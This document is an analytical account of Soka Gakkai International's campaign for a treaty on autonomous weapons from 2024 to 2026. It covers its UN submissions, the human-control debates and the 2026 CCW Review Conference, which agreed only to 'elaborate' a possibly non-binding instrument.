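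SGI included its demand for a treaty in its written suggestions for the Pact for the Future, a declaration that UN member states adopted in September 2024. *Inputs for the Pact for the Future* asks states to start negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapon systems" and to finish by 2026. SGI placed this among its five points on peace and security and left the chapter on technology blank.

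The form is undated, but SGI probably wrote its input after 5 October 2023, because the wording almost exactly matches a joint appeal that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric made that day. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by the coalition's research arm, Automated Decision Research, quotes the appeal. By borrowing the phrase, SGI tied its request to a deadline that Guterres had already endorsed, but the phrase didn't specify which weapons SGI wanted to prohibit.

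### What SGI did in New York

SGI does not seem to have used the most obvious opportunity to put its view on the record, the Secretary-General's 2024 invitation to comment on autonomous weapons. His report (UN General Assembly document A/79/88) includes the comments that arrived by 25 May, but SGI is not among the civil society groups listed there. Four endorsers of the interfaith statement are, including the Sustainable Peace and Development Organization from Pakistan. SGI may have replied late, in which case the UN would have posted its comments on a website instead.

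The Stop Killer Robots coalition did reply, asking in its *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) for the two-tier treaty and a General Assembly mandate to negotiate it. Automated Decision Research also lists the CARICOM declaration among the submissions, so a text from a conference SGI helped organise reached the Secretary-General as the view of Caribbean governments.

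At the First Committee, SGI's work on autonomous weapons was mostly indirect. Its side event in October 2022 was about disarmament education, and the speakers discussed nuclear weapons. In October 2023, as Austria put forward the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, SGI, the coalition and Amnesty International launched an exhibition on digital dehumanisation near UN Headquarters. About 62 people came, including diplomats. Tomohiko Aishima of SGI told them that the heart of the issue was "the radical negation of others", as Soka Gakkai International's *New Exhibition Explores Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Digital Dehumanisation* (2023) reports.

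In 2024 SGI followed the First Committee's discussions and endorsed joint statements on subjects such as gender, disability and the environment, according to Soka Gakkai International (2024). No statement to the committee on autonomous weapons in SGI's name alone was found for 2022, 2023 or 2024. The Stop Killer Robots coalition spoke for its members, and in October 2024 it told delegates that Israel's reported use of military AI tools in Gaza showed the harm of reducing people "to data points" (Stop Killer Robots, 2024).

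### The side event of August 2024

On 27 August 2024 the World Council of Churches hosted "An Interfaith Dialogue on Killer Robots" in Geneva, with the coalition's support, as a side event at that week's GGE session. Jennifer Philpot-Nissen of the council moderated. Ramsay-Jones represented SGI and was joined by Kolade Fadahunsi, a Methodist minister from Nigeria, Raza Shah Khan of the Pakistani organisation, and Simin Fahandej of the Bahá'í International Community. About 40 people attended, according to both SGI and the council.

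Ramsay-Jones returned to the argument from racial bias. The World Council of Churches quotes her as saying that autonomous weapons would "exacerbate existing inequalities" and have lethal consequences for marginalised groups. Soka Gakkai International reports that she also appealed to the Buddhist belief that no person or thing exists in isolation, and so "you cannot build true happiness on someone else's suffering". This belief explains why a Buddhist might care about people on the other side of a war, but it applies equally to a rifle, so her case against autonomous weapons in particular depended on the argument about bias.

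Other panellists spoke more directly about human control. Fadahunsi asked who would bear the sin if a machine killed without it, putting the legal problem of accountability in religious terms. Shah Khan made the clearest call for a treaty, urging states to build consensus and trust towards a binding instrument.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some governments see no need for new law. Humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Using a weapon is already illegal if nobody can use it within those rules, and banning any other weapon would take away one that has lawful uses, so it is unclear what a treaty would add.

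In its 2024 submission, Australia wanted states to agree on how existing law applies before they pursued a new instrument. It also said that humanitarian law contains no express requirement of human control. Canada thought it unclear which gaps a treaty would fill. The United Kingdom has said existing law is sufficient, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN and disagrees with the government on this.

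Docherty replies that humanitarian law was written for people, by drafters who could not have foreseen fully autonomous weapons, so states need clear rules to interpret it consistently. The 2024 submissions support this. Brazil found an implicit requirement of meaningful human control in humanitarian law, while Australia found no express one. Both could be right, since a requirement can be implicit without being express, but a commander might get different advice in Brazil and Australia about how much control the law demands.

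A treaty might only shift the disagreement to what "meaningful" means. Docherty answers that law often relies on such standards, such as "effective control", and that courts and practice make them clearer over time. That seems fair, although clarification could take a long time for weapons whose use rarely comes before a court. It is easier to accept her other point, that the proposed treaty would also cover developing and producing the weapons and their use by police, where much of humanitarian law does not apply.

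None of this fully answers SGI's objection, which is that killing people because they match a profile is wrong even when the strike is lawful and accurate. On this view, a ban on targeting people should rule out even weapons that might have lawful uses, and the dispute with Australia or Canada is about whether dignity is a good enough reason to ban them.

Automated Decision Research counted 58 submissions from states and groups of states in 2024, of which 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument and 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Only 12 mentioned the need to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, a prohibition that Soka Gakkai International would call for "above all" in 2026.

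## 2025 and 2026: a ban on targeting people and the failed bid for negotiations

In 2025 SGI sent the UN a paper on military AI and supported a Brazilian-led attempt to start negotiations. In July 2026 it asked states to negotiate a treaty whose main elements would include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Four months later the CCW's Review Conference ended without any commitment to a treaty or to that ban.

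### The 2025 submission on military AI

SGI apparently missed the Secretary-General's 2024 invitation to comment on autonomous weapons, but in 2025 it sent him its views on military AI. *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, a three-page paper in SGI's own name, covers surveillance, logistics and software that helps officers make decisions, as well as autonomous weapons. A program that lists suspected fighters for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, but it can go wrong in much the same ways.

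SGI first argued that the opacity of these systems makes it difficult to assign responsibility. When a system picks the wrong target, the fault may lie in the data, the algorithm or the situation in which the army used it, and it may be unclear which. This argument is only partly convincing, because a state can owe reparations for an unlawful strike whatever caused the error. The argument is stronger for individuals. A court generally needs some proof of what a commander intended or knew before it can convict, and a commander who relied on a system that had passed its tests could honestly say that nobody foresaw the error.

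The paper's best point is about speed. Armies want to decide faster than their opponents, and SGI warned that this "closes down the possibility of meaningful human control". Suppose software proposes a target every ten minutes. An analyst has time to watch the footage, find out who else is in the building and ask for a second opinion. If the software proposes one every twenty seconds, the analyst can do little more than click to approve strikes that nobody has really understood or decided on. An army that kept the slower check might lose to one that had dropped it, so both have a reason to drop it.

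SGI also worried that forces that react too quickly would escalate a tense situation instead of negotiating. If two air defence systems each treat the other's response as an attack, a false radar reading could lead to an exchange of missiles before either government hears of it. SGI added that faster decisions have yet to prove an effective way of resolving conflicts, but armies do not usually claim that they are. They want speed to win battles, or to stop a missile that will hit a ship in ten seconds. SGI's argument therefore applies better to planned attacks than to ship defences like the Phalanx.

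SGI mostly repeated Ramsay-Jones's argument about bias, but it also raised concerns about the vast amounts of data that military AI needs. It objected both to the surveillance involved in collecting the data and to the errors that come from incomplete data. These objections are in tension. An army could reduce bias against a minority by filling gaps in its data, but that might mean more surveillance of the people SGI wanted to protect.

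SGI's last concern was proliferation. It expected an arms race and feared that autonomous weapons in particular would spread to non-state groups and increase crime. Armed groups do not sign treaties, so a treaty could help only indirectly, by stopping the states that join from making and exporting the weapons. A group with some skill could still build a crude version from civilian parts.

SGI described its concerns about military AI and urged regulation, but it proposed no treaty text. It did not ask for negotiations or repeat its demand to ban weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control.

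### Support for negotiations in New York

On 12 and 13 May 2025 the General Assembly held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, which 96 states attended. SGI seems not to have spoken, though it may have attended. UNODA posted statements by groups such as Amnesty International and Privacy International, but none by SGI. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* lists ten coalition members that spoke, and SGI is not among them.

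SGI was more active at the First Committee that autumn, mainly as a co-signatory. SGI's *Building Hope in Difficult Times* (2025) reports that SGI endorsed joint civil society statements on disability rights, gender and intersectionality, humanitarian disarmament, the environment in armed conflict, youth participation and emerging technologies, but it mentions no statement on autonomous weapons in SGI's name alone. Yanitra Kumaraguru spoke for Stop Killer Robots on 17 October and, like SGI in its submission, criticised "the quest for speed". She also asked states to begin negotiating a binding instrument urgently, which SGI had not done in its submission.

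On 6 November the committee adopted draft resolution L.41 on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the same figures as SGI. SGI acknowledged a slight decline from 2024 but called the trend encouraging, because several states had moved from abstaining or not voting to voting in favour, and the number of co-sponsors had risen from 26 to 31. This account is a little selective, since more states must have stopped voting in favour than started, and SGI did not say which. SGI also welcomed the support of many states for the paragraph containing the words "future negotiations" despite their doubts about that wording, though they risked little because the resolution was not binding.

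Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* is undated. The figure most likely comes from the First Committee's autumn 2026 session, because it matches none of the committee's earlier votes on the subject, which had 164 states in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. It is unclear what SGI did at the 2026 session.

SGI also supported the paper led by Brazil. In September 2025, Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil then submitted the statement to the CCW's November meeting as a working paper for 44 states. SGI called that meeting an immediate opportunity to win support for the paper, but its article is dated 6 December, after the meeting had ended, so it is better evidence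 of SGI's position than of any lobbying. The position was pragmatic, since SGI was willing to start from the rolling text even though it apparently contained no ban on weapons that target people.

### The statement of July 2026

SGI made its fullest case in its own name on 23 July 2026, when its Global Perspectives Committee, a group of SGI leaders from several continents, issued a statement. *SGI Issues Statement Calling for Early Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (Soka Gakkai International, 2026), a press release from Tokyo, calls it the committee's third. SGI published the statement as a public appeal before the Review Conference and did not deliver it there.

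Soka Gakkai International's main request in 2026 was a "comprehensive prohibition" on systems designed to select and attack human targets. SGI traced this to the GGE's March 2026 meeting, where it says the ICRC proposed a provision banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons as essential for compliance with humanitarian law. The coalition backed the proposal, and SGI aligned itself with both. SGI had supported such a ban since at least May 2023, when it endorsed an interfaith statement that included one. SGI put the ban first in 2026, though the 2023 statement had given it no more weight than the ban on uncontrollable weapons.

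SGI probably did so because the experts' draft already dealt with human control but did not prohibit weapons that target people. At the GGE's final session in September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still asking states to extend the prohibitions to such weapons, though it said "these changes can wait for negotiations". SGI wanted the ban included from the start, and hoped the GGE's report would set out a clear policy for negotiating a treaty "that incorporates a ban on antipersonnel AWS". Including the ban that early would have made it harder to drop later, but would also have given reluctant states another reason to refuse negotiations.

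The ICRC and SGI also had different reasons for opposing autonomous weapons that target people. A machine that could reliably recognise a soldier trying to surrender would weaken the legal reason that SGI attributes to the ICRC, but not SGI's own objection that the weapons reduce people to data.

SGI's proposed ban on systems "designed" to target people might not cover a weapon built to attack trucks that an army later reprogrammed to attack the drivers. The Caribbean declaration of 2023 avoided this gap by covering weapons used against people. SGI presumably wanted to cover them too, since it also called for a ban on "antipersonnel" systems, though it did not define the word.

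SGI wrote that support for "meaningful human control" had been growing at the GGE, and that the March meeting had shown growing recognition of a need to strengthen it with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Delegates were already debating the meaning of the second phrase in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

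The newer phrase is not clearly stronger either. "Judgment" may add something, because an operator can have some control over a weapon without having judged the target. But "context-appropriate" can lower the standard as easily as raise it. One state might say that a crowded city requires an operator who sees every target, while another might say that heavy jamming makes it appropriate to proceed without such an operator. Hirotsugu Terasaki, who heads SGI's Peace Center, used the older phrase in the press release, so SGI may have seen little difference between the two.

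SGI explained the standard as requiring that machines alone never decide on attacks and that humans be meaningfully involved throughout a weapon's development and use. The first requirement is weak. A Harpy would meet it, because the crew that launches it has already made part of the decision. The second requirement is much stricter and closer to what the coalition wants.

The human involvement SGI asked for included legal responsibility, which the draft already covered. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the March session, welcomed a paragraph in the draft recognising that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". That wording rules out blaming the machine but does not settle which person is responsible.

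### Whether precise weapons would spare civilians

SGI also replied to states that argue autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties through more precise targeting. Their argument is stronger than Ikeda allowed when he dismissed it in 2019. An army fighting in a town where jamming has cut the radio link to its drones might have to choose between shelling a building with four gunmen inside and sending in a small autonomous drone that looks for people carrying rifles. The drone has a tiny explosive charge, does not panic or want revenge, and can wait for a clear view because losing it matters little. If shelling kills ten civilians on average and the drone kills two, banning the drone means eight more civilian deaths per attack on average. Its defenders only have to show that it does less harm than whatever the army would use instead.

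In response, SGI asked whether such weapons would still be acceptable if other states built them and used them against "one's own people". It cited Ikeda's 2015 peace proposal on human rights, in which he observed that nobody accepts violence or oppression based on prejudice when it targets their own family, but that people often justify it when the victims belong to another group.

Taken literally, the question does not help SGI, because nobody wants an enemy to attack their people with any weapon. It would be fairer to ask people whether they would prefer shells or drones if the enemy were going to attack their town anyway. Anyone who believes the figures above should choose the drones.

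The question works better as a reason to doubt the figures. The army that uses the drone also tests it, decides what counts as a gunman and reports how many civilians died. People who trust their own army on all of this would probably not trust an enemy's, which might load a profile that fits any man carrying something long and thin, including a farmer with a spade. A treaty has to cover the least careful army as well as the most careful one, and a careless army may not use the weapon precisely even if the weapon is capable of it.

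SGI's statement also contains a Buddhist parable about restraint. After a king abandons the laws that protected his people's well-being, society decays until people hunt one another like deer. Some refuse to take part, saying, "If you do not harm me, I will not harm you." The survivors later welcome strangers as family. This mutual promise supports the case for a treaty, because a state gives up a useful weapon more readily if its enemies do the same. The argument holds only if the world would be worse with these weapons in every army than in none. SGI's main reason for thinking so was Ikeda's earlier point that states would use force more readily if fewer of their own soldiers died.

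SGI could have made a simpler reply. Much of the drone's precision comes from its sensors and small charge, and a drone whose operator approves each shot can have both. SGI's ban would leave that drone legal. Autonomy spares civilians only where an operator cannot do the job, for example because of jamming, and even then an army can sometimes guide the drone through a cable. In some cases, the ban would still lead to more civilian deaths. SGI would presumably accept this for the sake of human dignity, but it did not say so.

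### The final expert session and the Review Conference

The GGE met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair reported that the group had adopted its final text by consensus. Løvold calls the text heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch agrees in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the progress made, but considers it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The Review Conference had to decide whether to start them.

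Support for negotiations had grown. By September the joint statement had 47 backers, although SGI had written in July of a "joint statement now supported by 70 states". Automated Decision Research counted 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, by adding other statements, including one from the African Group. SGI also wrote that the original 42 states were ready to negotiate a legally binding instrument, but they had said only "an instrument". Some of the 76 had not yet explicitly supported a binding one.

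That distinction mattered at the conference, which opened on Monday 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and states had to continue informally. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites news reports that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Even so, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. At the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

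The majority then gave way step by step. By Friday afternoon the draft called for a "framework protocol" instead of an ordinary protocol, a term nobody seemed to understand. Later versions described an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, states were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. On 21 November states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will report back in 2028.

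The two o'clock text left open whether the result would be binding, so the states that wanted a treaty had given up a binding mandate even before the word "negotiate", which Russia refused, was removed. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes another diplomat from a country that wanted new law, who called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, hailed it as a significant achievement.

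SGI had asked for negotiations on a treaty, but the new talks will be about an instrument that may not be binding. The decision does not include a ban on weapons that target people, and it no longer contains the general reference to prohibitions that would most naturally have covered one. A state can still propose such a ban in the talks, but any other state can block it. Human control and legal responsibility are in a slightly better position because the experts had worked on wording for both, though neither became law in November.

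Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules along with the United States. Japan's position was a particular setback for SGI because Ikeda had hoped in 2019 that his own country would work with the states seeking a ban.

It is unclear whether SGI spoke at the conference or commented on it afterwards. Løvold, Stanciuc and Reuters mention neither, though they would have had little reason to report a short NGO speech. The cancelled meetings and the exclusion of observers left few chances to give one. Nicole van Rooijen, the coalition's executive director, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

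The coalition had prepared for failure by writing in August that states that still valued international law must go ahead without any that would not join the effort (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). SGI had promised in July to build public support for a binding treaty, but it did not say where states should negotiate one if CCW members could not agree.
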